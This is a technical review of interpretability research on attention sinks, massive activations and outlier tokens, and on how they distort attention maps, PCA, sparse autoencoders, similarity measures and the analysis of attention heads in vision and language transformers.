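|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25 → 4 | 0 → 47 | 57 → 67 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24 → 5 | 0 → 41 | 54 → 68 | 73 → 73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34 → 5 | 0 → 72 | 44 → 65 | 71 → 68 |
| Pixtral-12B | 57 → 2 | 0 → 16 | 40 → 51 | 50 → 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4 → 3 | 28 → 23 | 63 → 63 | 68 → 61 |

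In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest patch was never on the target before the edit. After the edit, it was on the target in 47 percent of cases, averaged over the layers examined, and the model gave the same answer as before to 99 percent of the questions. The target became the brightest patch because the sinks were no longer brighter, although it gained no attention.

Dengjia Zhang and colleagues describe the sinks' attention as borrowed from the text sink, because it returned there after the edit. Much of that return follows from the softmax. Within a head, lowering one token's score raises all the other weights by the same factor, so the other token with the most attention gains the most. "Borrowed" describes the arithmetic well, but the attention's return is not separate evidence of where it came from.

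The answers survived because the sinks contributed little to the attention output. At the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29 to 77 percent of the image attention but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the output's length. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and pointed in roughly the same direction as the text sink's.

A simpler correction is to blank out every image token that receives more than 100 times an even share of attention. In the upper half of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, this put the brightest patch on the target in 20 percent of images, compared with 45 percent for the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no sinks, it lowered the figure from 62 to 50 percent, because 85 percent of the tokens above the threshold were inside the target box. High attention alone therefore cannot distinguish a sink from an object that the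 model has found.

The key edit can fail too. It lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy by seven points on V\* and by 13 to 14 points on another benchmark. In the model's second layer, moving a few keys to the median created a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times an even share of attention. With the edit restricted to the upper three quarters of the layers, accuracy was within a point of an unedited rerun.

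To measure how much a misleading map hurts accuracy, the team built a system that zooms in when the model becomes uncertain during its reasoning. It crops the original photograph to the map's brightest region and shows the model the crop. Crops chosen with Qwen3-VL-8B's raw map contained the center of a target box 22 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the edited map. Across 28 pairs of model and benchmark, zooming raised accuracy by 2.9 points with raw maps and 4.1 points with edited ones. Most of the benefit came from seeing any crop, and editing the map added 1.2 points.

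The system reads its maps from near the middle of the network, where they depend most on the question. *SAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a VLM given three prompts. Attention in the early and late layers fell on nearly the same regions for all three, while attention in the middle layers changed with the prompt.

### Sinks that the model reads

Gemma-4 is the exception. Most of its layers use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens. When a large image separates the text sink from the question, the sink lies outside the question's window. At the layer where each model's image sinks are strongest, they receive 63 to 81 percent of the attention to the image. In the few layers with full attention, no image token stands out.

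Dengjia Zhang's team concluded that the image sinks stand in for the missing text sink. They tested this by shrinking the image until the whole prompt fit inside the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60 percent to 14–19 percent, and the text before the image received 37–49 percent. But most of that went to text tokens other than the sink, and the smaller image also showed less detail, so the test supports the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes.

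Unlike the sinks in the other models, Gemma-4's sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Their combined contribution was 1.0 to 1.2 times as long as the layer's whole attention output (the ratio can exceed 1 because other contributions partly cancel the sinks' contribution). Removing it greatly changed the output's direction. The key edit also noticeably changed the 12B model's predictions on V\*, but did not clear its attention map. On another set of high-resolution images, the edit hardly changed the predictions, and the team has not found out why.

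The model evidently uses these sinks, but perhaps not for information about the image. A long value vector could be nearly the same for every photograph. Comparing the sinks' values across photographs would settle this. Until that is done, deleting Gemma-4's sinks from a map risks removing something that affects the answer.

### Is attention to image sinks misallocated?

Kang and colleagues consider attention on image sinks wasted. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues disagree, because in their full-attention models the sinks took nothing away from the target. To test this, they spread the sinks' attention over the rest of the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised attention on the target by a factor of up to 2.6 but did not change accuracy. It also shifted the outputs more than the key edit did.

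The two experiments took attention from different tokens. Dengjia Zhang's team took it only from image tokens, so the image as a whole got no more than before. VAR also takes it from BOS and other text sinks. For general questions, VAR changes only heads where image sinks hold at most a fifth of the image attention, so most of the attention it moves probably comes from text. In the worked example above, BOS supplied 0.30 of the 0.33 moved. VAR's gains therefore support the claim that some heads benefit from more attention to the image better than they support the claim that image sinks take needed attention from the rest of the image. For the second claim, the later study by Zhang's team is more convincing, at least for models with full attention.

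*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) complicates the dispute by separating two kinds of image sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some arise inside the language model and have large values in coordinates 1415 and 2533. Others, three to five per image, begin as high-norm patches in the image encoder and have large values in three other coordinates. Each encoder sink received about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token.

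The encoder sinks appear to carry content. When Luo and colleagues decoded image tokens into words for 300 photographs of cats, these sinks produced "cat" and related words far more often than ordinary tokens did. The model did well on questions about the whole scene with only the encoder sinks as visual input, but did better on questions about local detail without them. This matches probing results for the outliers of plain ViTs, which encode the whole image but little about their own patch.

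Luo and colleagues warn that VAR may mix up the two kinds of sink. Their own measurements suggest that VAR would mostly miss the encoder sinks and count them as ordinary image tokens, because it finds sinks by the language model's coordinates. VAR hands out extra attention in proportion to what each token already has, so the encoder sinks would get about seven times as much of it as an ordinary image token. Some of VAR's gains could therefore come from the scene summaries in these sinks rather than from more attention to the object. The encoder sinks would probably also fall far short of the threshold of 100 times an even share, so the claim that models do not use their image sinks would not cover them.

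Even a map without sinks may still contain part of their influence. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, point out that ordinary image and question tokens also have a component along the sink's key. Lowering the sink's score alone leaves the ratios between the other tokens unchanged. Their method, SHRINK, removes a fraction β of this component from every key, which changes the ratio between tokens i and j by

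$$\Delta\log\frac{a_j}{a_i}=-\beta\,c\,(q\cdot u)\,\big((k_j-k_i)\cdot u\big)$$

where a is the attention weight, u is the sink key's direction and c is the usual scaling. If the query points along u, tokens with a small component gain attention relative to tokens with a large one.

SHRINK raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but by less than one point in two other models. Unfinished or unclear answers count as wrong, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B started at 42.6 percent on VSR, a true-or-false test where guessing gives about 50 percent. Some of its gain therefore probably comes from clearer answers rather than better vision. The experiment shows that the direction matters for attention among ordinary tokens, but it doesn't show that reducing it makes an attention map more faithful.

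### Reading concepts from attention outputs

Another approach reads concepts from the attention layer's output rather than from the attention weights. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) does this with Flux, a transformer that generates images from text by removing noise step by step. To find a cat and the sky in a photograph, the user adds a token for each. These concept tokens attend to the image patches and to each other, but the patches cannot attend to them, so adding the tokens does not alter the image.

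At each layer, every patch x and every concept c has an attention output, o_x or o_c, which is the weighted sum of value vectors. The map compares the two:

$$\phi(x,c)=\frac{\exp(o_x\cdot o_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(o_x\cdot o_{c'})}$$

Helbling and colleagues added a medium amount of noise to each photograph, ran the model, and averaged the maps from the last 10 of the 18 layers that keep text and image apart. They compared these maps with object outlines drawn by people. The table gives the average overlap as a percentage, calculated by dividing the shared area by the total area, as Caron and colleagues did for DINO.

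| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal-VOC, one class per image | Pascal-VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (outputs, Flux) | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
| Attention weights, Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Attention weights, DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| Attention weights, CLIP | 46.4 | 44.8 | – |

Within Flux, attention outputs were clearly better than attention weights on all three tests. Comparing value vectors alone gave an overlap of only 29.7 percent on ImageNet-Segmentation, so the improvement depends on combining weights with values. ConceptAttention beat DINO by only 1.6 points on the same dataset, even though its maps use the name of the object and DINO's do not. The original DINO also has no outlier patches, so its attention weights were a fairly clean baseline.

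Attention outputs should be less sensitive to sinks whose value vectors are short. If a sink adds the same vector s to every patch, the score of concept c rises by s · o_c everywhere. This can favor one concept across the whole map but cannot create a single bright patch. A patch with an unusually long output vector could still stand out, because the vector's length scales all the patch's concept scores and the softmax then pushes them toward 0 or 1.

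Helbling and colleagues did not measure sinks in Flux, so the better overlap may have other causes. For instance, the concept tokens collect information from the photograph in a way that the words of an ordinary prompt do not. Copying a sink's key onto random patches, as Dengjia Zhang's team did in VLMs, would show whether the output maps stay clean when the attention weights do not.

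## How outlier tokens distort decompositions of activations

PCA, most clustering methods and SAEs measure distances and errors by their squares, so a token's influence on them grows with the square of its length. In DINOv2-g, about 2.37 percent of patches have roughly ten times the usual norm. If ordinary patches have norm 1 and the outliers have norm 10, the outliers' share of the total squared norm is

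$$\frac{0.0237\times 10^2}{0.0237\times 10^2+0.9763\times 1^2}\approx 0.71$$

In a language model, a single token can dominate even more. If one token has norm 1,000 and the 256 tokens that carry the text each have norm 10, the single token accounts for 1,000,000 of the total squared norm of 1,025,600, or 97.5 percent.

PCA without centering finds the direction with the largest sum of squared projections. In this example, that sum is at least 1,000,000 along the long token's direction and at most 25,600 along any perpendicular direction, so the first component points almost exactly along the long token's vector. Centering (subtracting the average vector first) hardly helps, because it removes only 1/257 of the long token's squared length.

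K-means clustering, which minimizes squared distances to the cluster centers, has the same problem. If the long token shares a cluster with even one ordinary token, the error is about 500,000, far more than all the ordinary tokens combined could add. With two clusters, k-means will therefore put the long token in one and all the ordinary tokens in the other.

Training an SAE on squared error similarly favors reconstructing the high-norm token accurately. A 1 percent error in that token's norm adds as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct an ordinary token at all.

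Cosine similarity divides by length, so a long token gets no extra weight. But it fails when one coordinate is large in every token. If two vectors both have the value 100 in one coordinate and unrelated values of about 1 or −1 in 767 others, their cosine similarity is about 0.93.

### One token can lower the entropy of a whole layer

Researchers sometimes summarize a layer by how evenly its token vectors spread over different directions. They stack the vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix X and compute its singular values σ_j, which measure the spread along a set of perpendicular directions. With p_j as each direction's share of the total σ², the entropy is

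$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

It is zero if all the vectors lie on one line and highest if they spread evenly. In many language models it drops in the middle layers and recovers toward the end, a pattern known as a compression valley.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the valley to massive activations in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. Let M be the squared norm of BOS, R the total squared norm of the other tokens, and θ_i the angle between BOS and token i. Their theorem states that

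$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

σ_1² is the largest sum of squared projections of the tokens onto any single direction. Projecting onto the direction of BOS gives M from BOS itself and ‖x_i‖²cos²θ_i from every other token, so σ_1² is at least the sum of these terms.

With c = M/R, it follows that the first direction's share is at least p = (c + α)/(c + 1). The entropy is highest when the remaining share spreads evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the number of directions the vectors span. This gives the bound

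$$H\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1)$$

For the 257 tokens above, c is about 39. Even if α is zero, the entropy is at most 0.37 bits, compared with a maximum of 8 bits for 257 evenly spread vectors.

The bound was nearly exact in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the BOS token's norm correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy and at 0.58 with changes in the share of sink heads.

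The team also removed what the first layer's MLP adds to BOS in Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of sink heads fell from at least 85 percent to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the massive activation in several stages, and the entropy valley disappeared only when the team removed every stage. In some models, sinks persisted even without the valley. Gemma 7B produces the imbalance in the opposite way, because its BOS vector is long from the start and the other tokens' vectors shrink in the middle layers and grow again later.

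Entropy can therefore dip even if the text tokens' vectors don't change. Suppose 256 text tokens keep the same perpendicular vectors of norm 10 in every layer, while the norm of BOS rises from 10 to 1,000 and later falls back to 10. The entropy drops from 8 bits to 0.37 and then recovers. The theorem does not bound the entropy of the text tokens alone.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as a stage in which the model compresses information. They note that classifiers trained on the hidden vectors do best at 25 to 75 percent of the network's depth, where the valley is deepest. But BOS has the same vector for every text, so the low entropy it causes cannot make texts easier to classify. The classifiers might instead do well because sinks limit mixing in these layers. The MLP experiment can't separate these explanations, because it removed the sinks along with the massive activation.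 Dropping the BOS row from the matrix and recomputing the entropy, with the model unchanged, would be more informative.

### Rogue dimensions

Distorted similarity measures were a known problem before anyone described massive activations. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine similarity of two vectors into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

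They averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, an older language model, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for at least 99 percent of the average similarity. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions.

Removing one to five rogue dimensions changed which tokens looked alike. In layer 11 of BERT, similarities computed without one dimension explained only 5 percent of the variance in the original similarities, compared with 99.8 percent in Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector.

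Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's predicted words. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not have the largest effects, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The researchers recommended standardizing each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After standardizing, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgments of word similarity.

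*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested how much this matters for sentence vectors, using 19 models, 19 similarity measures and seven datasets. The larger the share of variance in a model's single most variable coordinate, the more the best alternative tended to beat cosine similarity (linear correlation 0.95). In the ten models with evenly spread variance, the average gain in rank correlation with human labels was 0.001. In the other nine it was 0.055, and a measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates achieved almost all of that gain.

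The gain persisted when Parupudi rescaled every vector to length 1, so the problem lies in the vectors' directions. Parupudi restored cosine similarity by removing the dominant directions, but this also removed any content those directions held.

Massive activations affect a few tokens, while a rogue dimension can affect all of them, so the two need different remedies, although Parupudi treats them as the same phenomenon. Averaging over tokens can turn massive activations into a rogue dimension. Suppose a sentence vector is the average of its token vectors, and the first token always has the same vector, with norm 1,000. That token adds the same vector of length 50 to the average for every 20-token sentence. For a 40-token sentence it adds a vector of length 25, so the sentence vector depends partly on sentence length.

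### Sparse autoencoders that rebuild one direction

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the damage to SAEs directly. They trained SAEs that could use 64 features per token on middle layers of ten language models, repeating each run with different random seeds. The first principal component, PC1, held between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance.

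The usual score for an SAE is the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained (FVU). If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}=w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstructed the first principal component (PC1) almost perfectly, so the unexplained share of total variance was close to the unexplained share outside PC1 multiplied by 1 − w, where w is PC1's share of the total variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Published SAEs can have a milder version of this problem. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, the unexplained share outside PC1 was about 2.1 times the unexplained share overall.

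Outlier tokens also affect the features. Let PC1 be the horizontal axis, and suppose the SAE has to reconstruct the vector (6, 0). It can use one feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 6, or two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 5, whose vertical parts cancel. Both solutions are exact and stay within the limit of 64 features. In a space with thousands of dimensions there are infinitely many such combinations, and each training run finds a different one. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features tiles.

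Tiles also look important. Removing the second feature leaves (3, 4), which is too short along PC1 and also wrong in the vertical direction. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of a top feature that lies outside PC1, they reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage in the four models tested. So most of the damage comes from breaking the cancellation, and it doesn't show that the model uses a concept in that direction.

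In five of the ten models, an average of at least 43 of the 50 features with the largest effects had no match in another training run, compared with an average of 19 to 27 for 50 features picked at random. The table shows how often the top 50 recurred in SAEs that limit the number of active features and in SAEs that penalize the features' total strength.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Top 50 recurring, limit on number | Top 50 recurring, penalty on strength |
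|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

The penalty works because the single aligned feature has a lower total strength than the pair (6 versus 10). In separate runs on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan kept the limit and added the penalty, which raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. Llama does better than expected from its PC1 share because its tiles fire almost only on BOS, so they account for less of the measured importance.

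Delisle and Tan correct for this by removing PC1 from the activations, training the SAE on the rest, and adding PC1 back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the recurrence of the top 50 from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The error outside PC1 fell by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5 percent in the other models tested. The comparison slightly favors the correction, since the corrected SAE gets one exact coefficient in addition to its 64 features.

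Two different interventions corrected the ranking, which is strong evidence that massive activations produce unstable top features. Most of the instability in the rest of the dictionary has another cause, since only 44 to 68 percent of all features recurred even after the correction.

### Filtering and normalizing before training

SAE builders handle outlier tokens in different ways, and each choice hides something. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) excluded BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens from both the training and evaluation of more than 400 SAEs on Gemma 2. For its SAEs trained on a chat version of the model, it also excluded the tokens that open the user's turn, because these have much larger norms and are the same in every document.

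This filter keeps BOS from distorting the dictionary, but the dictionary has no features for what BOS contributes, and the published error figures exclude BOS. A researcher who then applies the SAE to BOS is using it on a kind of vector that was not in its training data. The filter also misses outliers in other positions. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Researchers therefore need to check the norms after filtering.

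Lieberum and colleagues also divided all activations by one fixed number, chosen to make the average squared norm 1. This makes training settings easier to transfer between layers, but it leaves every token's share of the total squared norm unchanged, even a share as large as 97.5 percent.

Fel and colleagues instead trained on all 261 tokens of each image: 256 patches, four registers and CLS. The resulting dictionary covers every token type, but a single reconstruction score can hide large differences between them. Their score of more than 88 percent could reflect excellent reconstruction of the registers and poorer reconstruction of the patches, or the reverse. Separate scores for each type would show which. Varma and colleagues avoided competition between token types by training separate SAEs, but this makes the features harder to compare.

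The rule for choosing active features can also favor long vectors. A standard SAE scores a feature by the inner product of its direction with the activation, so a token ten times as long gets scores ten times as high. Fel and colleagues kept the highest scores in a whole batch, eight per token on average. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that under this rule, long tokens can take more than their share of the active features. They replaced the inner product with

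$$s_i(x)=e^{b}\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x,w_i)+b_i$$

where w_i is the feature's direction, b and b_i are learned constants, and training chooses the exponent a. An exponent of 1 gives the usual score, apart from a constant factor, and 0 ignores length. In Qwen3-8B, training settled at about 0.26, so a token ten times as long scores only about 1.8 times as high, apart from the constant b_i.

The new SAE matched the standard one in overall reconstruction quality but was better at isolating concepts that people recognize. The average accuracy of the best single feature on eight classification tasks rose from 67 to 81 percent. Features that only the standard SAE had learned fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. Giving long and short tokens equal weight in training barely helped, so in this model the selection of features did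 more harm than the squared-error loss.

Naihin and Stambler also report that the standard SAE's reconstructions of the longest quarter of activations were 9.5 times too long. This is hard to reconcile with the SAE explaining 77 percent of variance overall, because errors that large in a quarter of the tokens should push that score far below zero. The two figures were probably computed on different tokens or averaged differently. The discrepancy does not affect the result on the eight tasks, where the standard SAE was better only on sentiment.

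Other builders rescale each activation to a common length before training. In the example with 257 tokens, this reduces the long token's share of the total from 97.5 to 0.4 percent. Naihin and Stambler found that swapping the directions of two tokens' vectors in Qwen3-8B changed the predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths, which suggests that rescaling loses little.

However, rescaling makes the differences between outlier tokens very small, as RMSNorm does in the language models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied. If an outlier patch in a ViT encodes the type of aircraft in its smaller coordinates, reconstructing those coordinates does little to reduce the error of an SAE trained on rescaled vectors. The SAE may learn a feature that marks the patch as an outlier but no feature for the type of aircraft.

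A concept can also depend on an activation's length. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each type of SAE can find only concepts arranged in certain ways. An SAE that keeps the k strongest features relies on concepts differing in direction. If two concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, rescaling all activations to the same length merges them before they reach the SAE.

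Dividing each activation vector by its length doesn't help when the same coordinate is large in every token, because that coordinate still dominates the rescaled vector. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes this problem in a transformer trained on birdsong. About 80 percent of the SAE's features never fired because coordinate 296 of 1,024 was always above 2,500, while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. The group fixed this by recording the activations after the model's own normalization layer, which also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The weight for coordinate 296 was close to zero, so little of it reached the later layers, and SAE training then worked normally.

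### Features that fire on many tokens

SAE features should fire rarely, but some fire on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies features that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, mostly in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. To test whether SAE training creates these dense features, the researchers removed the features' directions from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE had far fewer dense features than the original. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

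The dense features therefore reflect something in the model's activations, but that alone does not make them concepts, since massive activations are also real. The team tested the features for specific roles and could explain fewer than half of them.

Some dense features track position, and their strength rises or falls with the distance from the last period, the last line break or the start of the text. Those that track position within a sentence or paragraph occur mainly before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the network. Other dense features mark nouns, verbs and other meaningful words, or promote next tokens that start with a certain letter.

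Two of the dense features point in nearly opposite directions and together reconstruct most of PC1. Delisle and Tan also found two features closely aligned with PC1 in their own SAE for the same model, although they included the first position in training and Gemma Scope excludes BOS.

It is unknown whether any dense feature tracks attention sinks. In layer 25, about 40 percent of the dense features read from directions that have almost no direct effect on the next token. One pair of these features helps regulate the model's confidence. The model can lengthen a vector along these directions without favoring any word, and the final normalization then shrinks the vector's other components, which makes the prediction less certain. Other features in this group had no measurable effect on confidence, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues speculate that some of them carry a signal for attention sinks.

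They base this on *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024). In Llama 2 13B, an early MLP gives BOS a very long vector that lies almost entirely in such directions. Removing these directions from BOS alone sharply raised the model's prediction error. Swapping the components along these directions between different texts did not, because the swap leaves BOS unchanged.

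The Gemma Scope SAEs are poorly suited to finding this signal because they were not trained on BOS activations. They could still contain features for sinks on other tokens. One could test this by comparing how strongly a feature activates on a token with how much attention the token receives, separately for each position in the text. Cancedda's evidence on such tokens is inconclusive. From about layer 13, the vectors of tokens that received steady attention had more of their length in these directions than other tokens' vectors did, but they did not resemble the BOS vector.

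Vision models also have dense features for position. Fel and colleagues found three concepts that fired across their whole dataset and indicated whether a token was at the left, right or bottom of the image. Removing outlier patches would not remove these concepts. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) similarly reports that when models were given an input with no content, the structure they imposed on it lay in a few directions shared by many tokens, while registers affect only a few tokens.

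### Concepts that occur only on registers

To find concepts tied to one type of token, Fel and colleagues recorded where each of their 32,000 concepts fired in 1.4 million images. Only one fired exclusively on the CLS token, and it did so in every image, effectively labeling the token. Hundreds fired exclusively on register tokens. The examples they show respond to lighting, motion blur, the patterns of light under water, wide-angle distortion and artistic style.

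These concepts depend on the image, so they do more than mark a token as a register. They are also consistent with an earlier DINOv2 result, in which adding the registers to a classifier's input barely changed its ImageNet accuracy. Lighting and blur are of little help in identifying the object in a photograph, so registers could hold this information without improving the classifier.

Registers make up 4 of 261 tokens, or 1.5 percent. A dictionary that divided its 32,000 concepts in proportion to the number of tokens would therefore have about 490 for the registers, which makes the number of register-only concepts less remarkable. It would also have about 120 for CLS, so proportional division explains the contrast between the registers and CLS less easily.

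A concept may fire only on registers because of how the model stores information. A register starts from the same learned vector in every image, so its later vectors probably keep a large constant part. Fel and colleagues also required each dictionary direction to be a mixture of real activations, so a direction built from register activations would combine this constant part with, for example, dim lighting. It would then fire only on registers, even if patches encode dim lighting in the same way. Dim lighting would still be a genuine concept, but its restriction to registers would come from the constant part.

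Two experiments could distinguish between these possibilities. The first is to subtract each register's average vector over many images and train the dictionary again. If the lighting concepts then also fire on patches, the average vectors had confined them to the registers. The second is to darken or blur a photograph without changing the objects in it. A concept for lighting should respond to the darkening and much less to the blur. Researchers name the concepts by looking at the images in which they fire, and those images can have more in common than lighting. Underwater photographs, for instance, also share a color and a set of animals.

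## How sinks distort the analysis of attention heads

A researcher can leave a sink's vector out of an SAE's training data, but it is harder to leave the sink out of the analysis of an attention head, because each query's attention weights sum to one and removing one token changes the weights of all the others. Most methods for analyzing heads nevertheless explain one pair of tokens at a time. They can show why a token matches a query without showing whether it matches well enough to get more attention than the sink.

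### Explaining a score without its competitors

Query-key attribution, which Kamath and colleagues used on the "Aunt Sally" text, splits an attention score into terms for pairs of features and terms that involve a constant bias or the SAE's error. The bias terms can be informative. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, some heads attended to the right option partly because the query's bias matched a "correct answer" feature in the key. That term doesn't depend on the query's features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the query, and a multiple-choice prompt strengthens the tendency.

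The method still does not analyze the competition between positions. Its terms, including the negative ones, are available at every position, but someone has to search by hand for those that matter.

With a sink in the head, that gap becomes serious. Suppose a query can see only a sink with a score of 8 and one candidate token. If the candidate scores 6, its attention weight is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{8}}\approx 0.12$$

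At a score of 10, the candidate gets 88 percent of the attention. In another head, where the sink scores only 3, a candidate with a score of 6 would get 95 percent. The same feature pairs could produce the score of 6 in both heads, although the first head nearly ignores the token and the second attends to almost nothing else. The sink sets the threshold, so we can't tell when the head acts from an account that omits the sink.

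Attribution on the candidate's score alone can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a feature of the query adds 2 to the candidate's score and 5 to the sink's. With the feature, the scores are 6 and 8, and the candidate gets 12 percent of the attention. Without it, they are 4 and 3, and the candidate gets 73 percent. Attribution on the candidate alone would make this feature look like a reason to attend to it, when the net effect is to move attention to the sink and turn the head off. The "Aunt Sally" experiment avoided this problem by removing the feature only from the key of the "Sally" token, which leaves the sink's score unchanged.

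There is a fairly simple way to bring the sink in. The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so for candidate j and sink s

$$\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{is}}=\frac{q_i\cdot(k_j-k_s)}{\sqrt d}$$

The right side expands into feature pairs just as a single score does, and its positive terms explain why the candidate scores higher than the sink. This works well only if the SAE can represent the sink's vector. If the SAE was not trained on BOS, as with those in Gemma Scope, much of the sink's contribution would probably end up in the error term.

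The threshold may also vary less than the other scores. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* tested this in layer 24 of the language model OLMo-7B by adding one of 128 random tokens to the end of a short text. Across these queries and all heads in the layer, the scores for the two sinks (the first token and the period) varied much less than the scores for other tokens. The evidence so far covers only one layer and one short text, but if the result holds more widely, a researcher could measure the sink's score once per head and use it as a fixed threshold.

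*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also works on scores before the softmax. The method pairs each query with two keys, one that matches it in a given property and one that doesn't, while holding the other properties equal. It averages the products of query and key in each condition, and the difference between the two averages isolates the directions that carry the property. In a test on a single head trained to retrieve one item out of 16, swapping the relevant parts of two items' keys moved all the attention from one item to the other. But every query in this task had a matching item, so the head had no need for a sink. The same swap could move far less attention in a head that gives BOS most of its attention, because the matching key would also have to outscore BOS.

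### Dormant heads

A dormant head attends almost entirely to the sink and adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The same head can be dormant on one text and active on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that treats the first token as a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on GitHub code. Setting the head's output to zero clearly raised the model's prediction error on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text. Many other heads depend on context in a similar way, though the conditions are usually harder to identify.

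Someone who studied this head only on encyclopedia articles would conclude that it does nothing. Averaging over a mixed dataset can be almost as misleading. Suppose a head gives BOS 98 percent of its attention on 95 queries out of 100, and on the other five gives BOS 10 percent and an opening bracket 90 percent. Its average attention is 93.6 percent to BOS and 4.5 percent to the bracket. A head that gave BOS 93.6 percent on every query would have the same BOS average, so a test based on that average would classify both as sink heads. Plotting the distribution of BOS weights over queries would distinguish them, because only the first head's distribution has two peaks.

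*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Six scores measured the attention to the first token, how concentrated the attention was, the length of the value vectors (the first token's alone, or the average) and the length of the head's output (at the last token, or on average). The other six were the same scores divided by their layer averages. To test how many heads a model can do without, the team set the selected heads' outputs to zero while the models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They selected the heads afresh for every input.

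The table gives the largest percentage of heads that they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 4.6 | 12.2 |

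The average output length, divided by the layer's average, was the best score in eight models. The comparison slightly favors the right column, which takes the best of 11 scores for each model on the same test, but the gap in the OLMo models is far too large for that to explain.

The two kinds of score also select mostly different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each score to select about 10 percent of the heads. The selection based on attention to the first token overlapped by at most 19 percent with that of any other score, except the layer-normalized version of the same score. Random selection would give an overlap of about 10 percent. A sink pattern is therefore a poor indicator that a head's output is small.

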